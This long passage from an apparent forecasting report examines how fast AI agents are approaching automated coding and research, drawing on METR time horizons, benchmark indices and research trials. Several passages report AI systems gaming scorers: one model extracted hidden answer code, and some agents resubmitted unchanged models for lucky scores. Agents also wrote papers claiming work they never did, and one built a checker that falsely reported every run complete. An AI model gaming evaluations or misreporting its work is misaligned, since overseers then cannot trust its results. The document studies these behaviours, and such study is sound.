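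The four hours in a four-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. Their success rates also vary between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would therefore help with only some of the tasks it fails.

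### How fast horizons have grown

The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date. The slope gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months (95 percent confidence interval 166 to 240 days). They trust this slope more than any single model's horizon, because a suite with unusually easy tasks raises every model's horizon together.

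In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and recalculated the doubling time. It was 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024.

Some of this apparent acceleration came from the new tasks. With the old suite, METR had estimated a doubling time of 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new suite lowered the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. Adding 73 tasks and removing 15 shortened the doubling time by a fifth, so forecasters shouldn't treat the 89-day estimate as precise.

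Still, a doubling time of seven months looks too slow for recent models. On the newer suite, o3 had a horizon of 121 minutes. Doubling that every seven months gives less than six hours by February 2026, while doubling every four months gives about 11. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

The measurements are least reliable at the top of the range, where forecasters most need them. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes, but the best models now complete nearly everything in the suite. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Even for Claude Opus 4.5, the confidence interval on the newer suite ran from about 3 to 12 hours. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours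 are unreliable with these tasks.

Trends are also harder to interpret when models exploit the scorer. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts, so a point on the chart can now reflect a scoring decision as much as a difference in ability.

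In November, METR published new, harder evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

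### Epoch's combined index

A forecaster who doesn't want to depend on one set of tasks can combine many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. They assume that each model *m* has a single ability *C* and that each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is then

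score = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

If a benchmark's slope is 2 and a model's ability is half a unit above the benchmark's difficulty, the model's expected score is 73 percent. A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, because other models took overlapping sets of tests.

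The ability of the best available model rose by about 0.55 units a year. To make this easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues related ability to METR's time horizons. They fitted the relationship on about 60 percent of the models that had both measures and tested it on the rest. Ability explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62 percent for individual benchmarks. By their formula, a rise of 0.55 units a year means that the horizon doubles about every four months.

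Extending the trend to October 2028 gives an ability of about 4.4, which the forecast converts into a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95 percent range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These weeks seem to include nights and weekends, because the forecast's formula gives roughly 1,900 hours for an ability of 4.4, which is 11 weeks around the clock but nearly a year of full-time work.

Epoch's published index uses a different scale, on which the frontier has risen about 15 points a year since 2024. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. Together, these figures again imply a doubling time of about four months.

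The two measures agree well, but the index isn't independent confirmation of METR's trend. Its conversion to hours uses METR's data, and most of its benchmarks also have answers that a computer can mark. The index is better evidence that progress is broad than that it extends to work a computer can't mark.

### How long a horizon an automated coder needs

Kwa and colleagues chose one month, or 167 working hours, as their threshold. They reasoned that new employees often become productive after about a month, and that a system able to do month-long tasks could pick up background knowledge on the job as they do. They did not claim that such a system could automate all coding.

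The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has used much longer thresholds. Kokotajlo at first required a three-year time horizon for an automated coder, then cut this to one year in 2026.

One reason to ask for as much as a year, even though few programmers work that long without talking to anyone, is that METR's task lengths come from people who are new to the problem. Kwa and colleagues also tested a small set of real fixes to METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' results matched what the contractors' times predicted. If that ratio holds for long tasks, a 2,000-hour task on METR's scale would take someone who knows the project only 110 to 400 hours, or about 3 to 10 weeks.

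Nobody has tested whether the ratio holds for long tasks. It might shrink, because a contractor who spends months on a project stops being new to it. A one-year threshold would then require much more than a few weeks of an experienced programmer's work. The choice between a month, a year and three years therefore relies on judgement and very little data.

### A worked extrapolation

If the current horizon is 12 hours, reaching a horizon of *H* hours takes log₂(*H*/12) doublings. A month of work (167 hours) is 3.8 doublings away, which takes 15 months if each doubling takes four months and 27 months if each takes seven. A year of work (2,000 hours) is 7.4 doublings away, which takes 30 months at the faster rate and 52 at the slower.

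Requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 percent pushes the forecast date back further. Claude Opus 4.5's 80 percent horizon was 27 minutes, about a tenth of its 50 percent horizon of 289 minutes. Closing that gap takes 3.4 doublings, which adds 14 months at the faster rate or 24 months at the slower one. The table applies the same ratio to a model with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours.

| Target | Doublings | 89 days each | 4 months each | 7 months each |
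|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month, 50% success | 3.8 | 11 months | 15 months | 27 months |
| One year, 50% success | 7.4 | 22 months | 30 months | 52 months |
| Three years, 50% success | 9.0 | 26 months | 36 months | 63 months |
| One month, 80% success | 7.2 | 21 months | 29 months | 51 months |
| One year, 80% success | 10.8 | 32 months | 43 months | 76 months |

Counting from February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours, these dates range from early 2027 to mid-2032. Raising the target from a month to a year adds about as much time as raising the success rate from 50 to 80 percent. Kokotajlo's cut from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings and brings the date forward by about six months at the faster rate, or 11 months at the slower one.

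The 80 percent rows may be too pessimistic. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were usually 4 to 6 times shorter than 50 percent horizons, rather than 11 times shorter. A fivefold gap adds only 2.3 doublings, which take 9 or 16 months depending on the doubling time. The two horizons have also grown at nearly the same rate, so the higher standard delays the date without changing the slope.

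Whether an automated coder needs 80 percent success depends on the evaluator. If a test suite reliably catches failures, a system that succeeds half the time can try again, at least on tasks it sometimes gets right. If nothing catches them, even 80 percent is low, because a project with ten such steps would succeed only about 11 percent of the time.

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the seven-month trend to a one-month horizon in mid-2029, give or take about a year. They noted that the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 would bring that date forward to about 2027. They also said that most of their uncertainty was about whether the trend would change and whether the tasks resembled real work, neither of which the calculation accounted for.

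### From coding to research

An automated coder still needs someone to decide what to build. The AI Futures Project's model, published at the end of 2025, therefore divides progress toward autonomous research into stages.

The first stage ends with an automated coder. The forecaster chooses the current doubling time, the horizon required, and whether each doubling takes more or less effort than the last. One of the developers used a median doubling time of 5.5 months, slower than the recent trend, partly because the recent speed might be temporary. The model's horizons refer to a hypothetical extension of METR's task suite, since nobody has built and timed a full set of year-long tasks. The definition of an automated coder also includes a cost limit, so a system that could replace programmers only at enormous expense wouldn't count.

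The second stage deals with research judgement, which the developers call research taste. It covers choosing a direction, picking experiments and learning from their results. In the model, judgement determines how much progress a project gets from each experiment. Suppose a company has enough computing power for 1,000 experiments a year, and its typical researcher gets one useful result from every 50. The company then gets 20 useful results a year. Instant coding can't raise that number if computing power is already the limit. If better judgement produces one useful result from every ten experiments, the number rises to 100.

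The second stage ends when an AI system's judgement matches that of the best human researcher. The length of this stage depends on how good AI judgement is when coding is automated, how quickly it improves as training gets larger and more efficient, and how much automated coding speeds up the work in the meantime. A shortage of computing power for experiments reduces that speed-up.

This is much better than assuming that a long enough coding horizon amounts to autonomous research, because it turns the fourth premise, that the unmeasured steps won't hold the rest back, into something a reader can examine and change. But no equivalent of METR's chart supports the numbers for the second stage. Forecasters have years of data on how long a coding task AI can complete, but almost none on how many experiments a system with better judgment would save.

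The November update shows that this measurement is still at an early stage. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task that depends on knowing what is worth testing. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the results useful. The models tested could not yet do the task, and forecasters cannot extrapolate a trend from a score of zero.

Sarma and colleagues also note that most forecasts of advanced AI are for dates still in the future, so forecasters can't check how well calibrated they are, and that no independent group has validated the influential models. They add that a detailed model produces a precise-looking distribution of dates even when its most important inputs are guesses.

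### Clean tasks and real work

The most common objection to these forecasts is that METR's tasks are unusually easy to specify and score, a bias that Toner and colleagues found in evaluations generally. METR agrees that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work. It also found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

A gap like this can affect a forecast in two ways. If AI is always worse on real work by a constant factor, the trend continues at the same rate and the forecast date becomes later by a fixed amount. At four months per doubling, a tenfold gap adds about 13 months. If AI also improves more slowly on real work, the gap widens, and the date could be many years later.

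Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves. This suggests that progress on messier tasks lags by a fixed delay rather than a growing one. However, even the messier tasks were scored automatically, so the comparison can't show how fast AI is improving at work without automatic scoring.

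Naam compares horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index with data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their researchers give to AI, and argues that the gap between them is large and growing. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied.

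Part of the 33-fold gap probably arises because METR's task lengths are based on people new to a task, while the companies' estimates are based on experts. If the contractors' 5- to 18-fold ratio applies here, the unexplained gap falls to between 2- and 7-fold, which is a delay of 4 to 11 months at four months per doubling. Naam's evidence about the rate of growth is more damaging, because this difference in timing would not make the gap widen. But four months is a short period, and the answer depends on how the companies chose and timed their tasks.

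### Other tasks, other curves

Research includes many kinds of work, so it matters whether the trend in software also appears in other domains. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the time-horizon method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, though with less reliable data. METR found that horizons grew exponentially at broadly similar rates but differed greatly in length between domains. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

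The slope can differ too, even within programming. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug fixes from public software projects, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from the same period. They suspect that the benchmark's human labellers underestimated how long the easiest fixes take. That would make older models, which could do only the easy fixes, look weaker than they were and make progress look faster. Small errors in the human times can therefore change the doubling time a great deal.

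It is reasonable to forecast automated coding, the first stage of the AI Futures model, from the coding curve alone. That curve isn't enough to forecast the second stage, because choosing experiments may have its own horizon and slope.

### The shape of the curve

The worked example assumed that every doubling takes the same time. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Going from 12 hours to a year then takes about 22 months instead of 30. If each later doubling takes 10 percent more time than the one before, the same increase takes about 41 months.

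These three curves are almost impossible to tell apart at first, because they reach their third doubling after 10.8, 12 and 13.2 months and the confidence interval for a single model is far wider than that difference. In the long run they diverge greatly. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

METR defends the exponential curve on the grounds that it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR also considered a logistic curve, which levels off, but rejected it because growth showed no sign of slowing. It adds that tiny differences in early data lead to wildly different estimates of a logistic curve's ceiling. These are good reasons to describe past growth with an exponential, but they don't rule out a plateau, because the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential.

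Forecasters have to consider what is driving the trend. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in October 2025 that developers had already increased the computing power they used for reinforcement learning about a millionfold. This at most doubled the total cost of training, because they had started from almost nothing. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million. If much of the recent acceleration came from scaling up reinforcement learning, it will be hard to sustain.

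The curve could instead bend upwards if AI is already speeding up AI research, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports for that company. The AI Futures model includes this feedback, but a straight-line extrapolation does not.

### Reasoning from the difficulty of a task

Some researchers think forecasters should rely less on trends. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks AI can already do to some extent. For tasks it can't do at all, he argues, forecasters should estimate the difficulty of the task from how much computing power the human brain uses for it, how much training data exists, and what resources it takes to tell good attempts from bad ones.

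His main evidence is that earlier extrapolations now look narrow. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne reasoned that computers' abilities depended on programmers writing explicit rules for every contingency. In 2016, the researcher Andrew Ng made a table of AI's important abilities that included neither programming nor mathematics. Both mistakenly assumed that future systems would be just better versions of existing ones.

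Erdil also shows how to get a probability without a trend. The brain proves that a learning algorithm at least as good as the human one exists. The AI field has already used roughly 10^26 to 10^30 operations, and Erdil's upper limit for what evolution could have used is 10^45. He assumes that the total computation needed to find such an algorithm lies between these amounts, and he treats every tenfold step in that range as equally likely. If the field's total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three of at least 15 steps, which gives up to a 20 percent chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then notes that developers can trade one use of computing power against another, which should raise the figure again.

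This answer depends heavily on the upper limit. If 10^35 operations were certainly enough, the same reasoning would give between 33 and 60 percent before any adjustment. Forecasters using this method therefore still have to guess, but they guess the range of an unknown quantity instead of the shape of a curve.

Erdil's argument still gives a reason not to read METR's failed evaluation designs as a sign that automated research judgement is decades away, since models have gone from useless to competent at other tasks within a few years. He even expects AI to master scientific reasoning before many physical skills, because evolution had little time to make people efficient at it. But training also needs a way to tell good attempts from bad, and by Erdil's own criteria a task is harder to automate when that feedback is difficult to obtain. Feedback on the choice of a research question can take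 years to arrive.

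## Trials of AI agents on research projects

Forecasters can also test their predictions more directly by giving agents research projects and judging the results. These trials differ mainly in how much people decide beforehand. In the most tightly specified trials, people supply the problem, the starting code and a program that scores the answer. In the most open-ended ones, the agent gets only a field and an instruction to make progress in it.

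### Seven engineering problems

METR's RE-Bench sets seven research-engineering problems in machine learning, and a program scores each solution. Human experts worked on the same problems under time limits, a comparison that most later trials lack. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) recounts that the agents of 2024 and 2025 beat the experts under short time limits and lost under long ones. The agents were ahead at two hours, so the experts must have made better use of the extra time.

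Scores have since risen almost to the maximum. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, which draws its results from METR's records, gives pass rates of 19 percent for o3, 38 percent for GPT-5, 62 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. But GPT-5.3-Codex, released in the same month as Opus 4.6, passed only 25 percent.

The lab doesn't explain what score counts as a pass, so the 97 percent doesn't show that agents now beat experts when given a long time to work. Nobody seems to have repeated the human comparison with recent models. The records also come from the runs METR used to calculate time horizons, so they aren't independent evidence for the trend in those horizons.

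### Replicating papers and training models

In PaperBench, an agent has to reproduce a published machine-learning paper from scratch, and graders use a checklist developed with the paper's authors (Lee, Kim and colleagues, *Into the Unknown*, 2026). CORE-Bench is easier because the agent gets the original code and data. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) says that models now reproduce published research far better than they could two years ago.

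Replication tests whether an agent can turn a description into working experiments, but not whether it can choose a question or recognise a dead end, because the published paper already provides a question and an approach that worked.

Agents have also become good at training other models when a program scores the result. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly, developers report that agents beat their human baseline. PostTrainBench gives agents a fixed time to improve small language models on question-answering tests. Its scores don't always show how much humans helped. Kirgis and colleagues point out that someone had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early.

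Some closely specified tasks are still hard for agents. Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, from Terminal-Bench, has 70 tasks based on work that scientists have already done, and programs check the answers. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, solved 30 percent. But the organisers looked for tasks that would challenge leading agents, so this figure is a poor guide to how much ordinary scientific computing agents could do.

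### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested agents on a more realistic AI research task, training a model out of bad behaviour. Their Anthropic study of August 2026 covered ten failures that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, flattery of users, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

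For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then spent up to 48 hours searching for a training method. In each round, an agent read the others' results, proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and submitted it for scoring. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model.

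The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score)/(perfect score − old score).

A model that goes from 60 to 80 percent on a benchmark closes half the gap to 100 percent. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of the shares closed on three to five benchmarks. Closing 80 percent of one gap and 20 percent of another gives a score of 40 percent, where an ordinary average would give 50, and the whole score is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. Methods that significantly damaged the model's general ability didn't count.

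The agents mitigated all ten failures. Their top methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. The methods therefore probably did not merely exploit the scorer.

For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of search.

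Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers never saw how their ideas scored and couldn't revise them. This probably mattered a lot. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved general ability and scored above zero, and a second attempt might have fixed some of them.

The agents' figure is also the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 2 points, the top score would be about 5 points too high on average. Comparing each researcher's idea with an agent's first idea would have been fairer.

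Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from the human ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. This is some evidence that agents can choose a promising method without help. But people had already chosen which failure to fix and which benchmarks defined success, and the agents given a human idea could abandon it after trying it.

The agents' own ideas varied little. In the work on flattery, 98 percent of their methods used the same basic approach of training the model on its own better answers. A narrow range of ideas seems to do less harm when a fast evaluator can guide many small improvements to one idea.

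The study found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported method. Opus 4.8 judged its own model's behaviour, so it may have missed some cases.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat stronger model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training, scored 72 percent. The test was close to how a company would use automated research, but the audit measured only the ten failures the agent was trying to fix.

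*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on safety problems where people can't reliably judge the answer, research can look convincing but contain errors that neither they nor the agents notice. Chen and colleagues accept that their findings may not carry over to such problems.

### What the scientific method adds

*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) describes a system built on the idea that agents able to improve a score might do better on harder problems if they worked more like scientists. Its agent must state a hypothesis, predict a number, write the code, run the test, and explain any difference between the prediction and the result. When progress stalls, a second agent suggests a new way of looking at the problem, drawing on an unrelated field.

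The task was to write a program that finds short DNA patterns where proteins bind. The system's program was more accurate than STREME, a standard tool, on data for 132 proteins (0.842 against 0.803, where 1 is perfect), and ran 11 times faster.

Smith then tested whether the results were due to the scientific method. He chose the tests before running them, which makes it harder to select favourable results. Seven of the ten versions of the loop he tested did no better than independent sampling from the same model. The full system did worse than sampling and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The best version received only the problem, the required format and its last attempt.

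Smith concludes that automated research consists of sampling, selecting and remixing what a model learned in training. One task with a fast evaluator is too little evidence for such a broad claim. The best version of his agent had access to its previous attempt, so some feedback may have helped even though the worksheet of scientific steps did not. The experiment better supports the claim that an agent can write hypotheses and predictions without benefiting much from them.

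### Follow-up papers with a checklist

Lee and colleagues tested agents on research with no known answer. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Some involved finding a better method, but about half were more exploratory, such as working out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate. The agents saw the conditions in advance and had the original code and data, internet access and no time limit.

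Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 papers met every condition. In 114 papers, the judge found violations of the rules on honest reporting. Ninety of the papers didn't match their own code, and 68 claimed work that the agent hadn't done. The only agents with papers that passed the honesty check were GPT-6 Astra (11 of 15), GPT-5.6 Sol (6 of 15) and Claude Opus 5.5 (4 of 15).

The total of zero is partly due to the strict standard. GPT-6 Astra met 84 percent of the conditions that the scientists had set for the research itself, but failures compound across conditions, as they do across research steps. If each paper had 40 independent conditions, an agent that met each one 84 percent of the time would meet them all in about one paper in a thousand. An agent that met each one 98 percent of the time would meet them all in 45 percent of papers.

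Some conditions also concerned records more than science. The judge faulted 128 papers for missing or inadequate files, but only 83 for failing to meet the scientific targets. The judge was GPT-6 Astra, which also came first, and it may have been lenient towards its own papers.

Longer runs did not produce better papers. Among runs by the same agent, Lee and colleagues found almost no relation between the time taken and the conditions met. Claude Fable 5, for example, wasted time on a flawed check. It planned a set of experiments, left four out of the schedule, and wrote a checker that compared the results only with the schedule. The checker therefore reported 41 out of 41 runs complete, and the agent kept relying on it.

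### Two unpublished questions in AI

Most of those follow-ups were in physics, chemistry and quantum computing. Kirgis and colleagues tested AI research, with a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the result, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

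They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first was about whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits that researchers can measure and control by changing the model's weights. The second was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The task was to design an alarm that goes off when changes in the data make the model less accurate, but not when the changes are harmless. The design also had to use a distinctive feature of this kind of model.

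Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls, extra money for GPUs, and full internet access. People fixed a software bug, extended the original deadline by a day, and asked for a more readable draft, but gave no research advice.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The original authors thought the first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. They also found a few minor results interesting but firmly rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper scored 2 and the TabPFN paper 1.

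In the personality paper, the agent picked the traits by hand, and the measurements may have been circular. In the TabPFN paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent's alternative alarm also scored 0.76 on artificial changes in data but only 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5. Both reviewers found the writing hard to follow.

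According to the logs, the personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent gave up on six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests, and never seriously reconsidered them. Each agent started with its most ambitious idea, so repeatedly rejecting ideas too early left it with the weakest.

Both agents could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the points that the authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again, even though both had spent less than half of their budget for model calls.

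To check whether the software around the model had caused the earlier failure, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex system. This agent improved on the earlier run by finding a real dataset to test on. But it spent nearly all its money in about two days, left too little for large experiments and writing, and again produced no new contribution.

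The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The study discloses that several team members were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. These biases could explain a score of 3 instead of 4, but are less likely to explain scores of 1 and 2 for papers whose faults the AI reviewers also found.

A more important gap is the lack of a human control. The original research took months, and nobody gave other researchers six days on the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues argue that more time wouldn't have helped the agents, because they didn't use the time they had. That argument is persuasive for these agents, but we still don't know how well a good researcher would have done in six days.

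### Questions that agents choose themselves

In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at ICLR, a major AI conference. The system generates its own ideas, runs the experiments and writes the papers. One paper scored above the acceptance threshold in blind review, and the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand. Another company, Intology, reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted at the main ACL conference, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

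A paper's acceptance is weak evidence of research ability. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. Submitting several papers also raises the chance that one gets in. Sakana AI's result shows that an automated system can produce a paper that workshop reviewers accept, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

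Five more recent papers, in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), have similar strengths and weaknesses. Two AI reviewers gave them 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In 19 of 20 reviews, they judged that a reader could partly predict the main answer from the study's design. AI reviewers can be wrong about novelty, but the fault they found here is different from the unsupported claims in the TabPFN paper.

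Gusev and Bernal Neira report the most optimistic case. They gave groups of agents a topic or a whole field, tools and papers, and told them to make correct and useful progress without stopping. Within weeks, the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but they estimate that a full review would take months, so the share of the work that is correct is unknown. Much of the work was also theoretical, and a computer can check some of the proofs, so it is closer to the mathematical successes of 2026 than to experiments on AI systems.

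### Success at different steps

Across these trials, agents did best at the middle of the research process. In the Kirgis experiment, they got past every obstacle except one bug in the software that ran them. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. None of the trials involved training a leading model across thousands of chips, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that there is little data on how well AI can monitor and repair runs of that size.

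The agents were better at proposing ideas than one might expect from studies that found models' ideas to be narrow. In the Kirgis experiment, the authors recognised their own first thoughts in the agents' hypotheses. Chan, Padarath and colleagues also cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than experts. The agents' main weakness may therefore be in what they do once the first results come in, rather than in their first choice of an idea.

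Lee and colleagues examined the logs of 64 runs and found that agents had accepted inadequate checks of their own work in 58. In 34, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but wrote the problem down instead of fixing it. The agents in the Kirgis experiment responded to their reviewers' criticism in much the same way, but they were more honest. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or invented results in the final papers, and the main agent caught five false reports from its helpers.

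This weakness is easy to miss in a closely specified trial. Anthropic's agents didn't have to decide whether a result was good enough, because they could see its score on the leaderboard, and they lost half an hour on a bad idea. An agent working on an open question has no such score to show that it gave up too early or accepted a poor result.

### Whether specified tasks predicted open ones

Claude models provide the clearest comparison, since their near-perfect engineering scores did not bring success on open questions. Opus 4.6 passed 97 percent of its RE-Bench attempts, and its successor, Opus 4.8, mitigated all ten of Anthropic's failures. But neither of Opus 4.8's papers in the Kirgis experiment came close to acceptance, and none of its 15 follow-up papers passed even the honesty check.

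Scores on specified tasks didn't reliably predict how models ranked on the follow-up papers either. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent on Terminal-Bench-Science and GPT-5.6 Sol scored roughly 22 percent, but on the follow-up papers, GPT-5.6 Sol met 75 percent of the research conditions and Opus 5 met 67 percent. This reversal is only suggestive, because the difference on Terminal-Bench-Science could be partly luck and another OpenAI model judged the papers.

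However, newer models improved on the open tasks. The share of research conditions met rose from 60 percent for Opus 4.8 to 80 percent for Opus 5.5, and from 75 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 84 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Scores on specified tasks may therefore be a fair guide to whether models are improving at open research, but a poor guide to how far they have progressed. Gusev and Bernal Neira make the related point that a failure is evidence about one model on one date. The models Kirgis tested are no longer the strongest.

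The two kinds of trial also set different standards. Anthropic's agents succeeded by improving on an untrained model and on ideas that people had never tested. The agents in the Kirgis experiment failed because they did not write a paper worthy of a top conference. They would have passed a lower standard, such as finding something that interested the original authors. This difference may explain some of the apparent gap between specified and open research.

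It is also unclear how much the gap matters for AI progress. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended and how much consists of improving a known score.

Very few trials test agents on open research questions. Kirgis and colleagues had experts grade answers to only two such questions in AI. Agents with a 50 percent chance of success on each question would still fail both a quarter of the time. Lee and colleagues used 15 follow-ups, but most were in other sciences, and all nine agents worked on the same 15. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in none of its 15 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 18 percent.

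## Measurements from inside AI companies

Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended and how much consists of improving a known score. The companies have relevant records, and Anthropic and OpenAI published some of them in 2026. The figures cover how much code AI writes, how long agents run, and how often researchers have to step in. All of them come from the companies, which choose what to measure and release. METR examined Anthropic's data as an outsider but also relied on what the company gave it.

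### Code written by AI

The simplest measure is the share of new code that AI writes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the company's code at more than 80 percent in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

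Anthropic measures the share of lines merged into its production code that it can attribute to Claude. This share is lower than the 90 percent or more that its leaders have also cited, which includes scripts and experimental code. The lower figure probably understates Claude's share, because it misses some of Claude's lines and people didn't type all of the remaining ones. But the share of lines Claude writes doesn't measure its share of the work. For example, if an engineer spends a morning working out why a training run is unstable, then asks Claude for a 200-line fix, the line count leaves out the engineer's diagnosis.

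Output per engineer has risen too. It was flat from 2021 to 2024, but in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Some of the code is for jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Without Claude, nobody would have spent that time on it, so the fixes didn't put Anthropic four years ahead.

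Thomas Kwa, first author on METR's time-horizon study, considered what the eightfold rise in code output implies about researchers' real gains. Part of his argument concerns bottlenecks. If engineers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work that every piece of code also needs, even instant coding could only double the code they finish. To finish eight times as much, they must have spent at least seven eighths of their time coding before. If they spent less, each line now gets less of the other work, such as thinking about whether it is worth writing. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

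A commenter on Kwa's post describes a team that can now test more product ideas at lower cost but finds good ones "about as often as before". Measuring that team's activity would show a large gain, even though the number of good ideas it finds has barely changed.

### What staff believe

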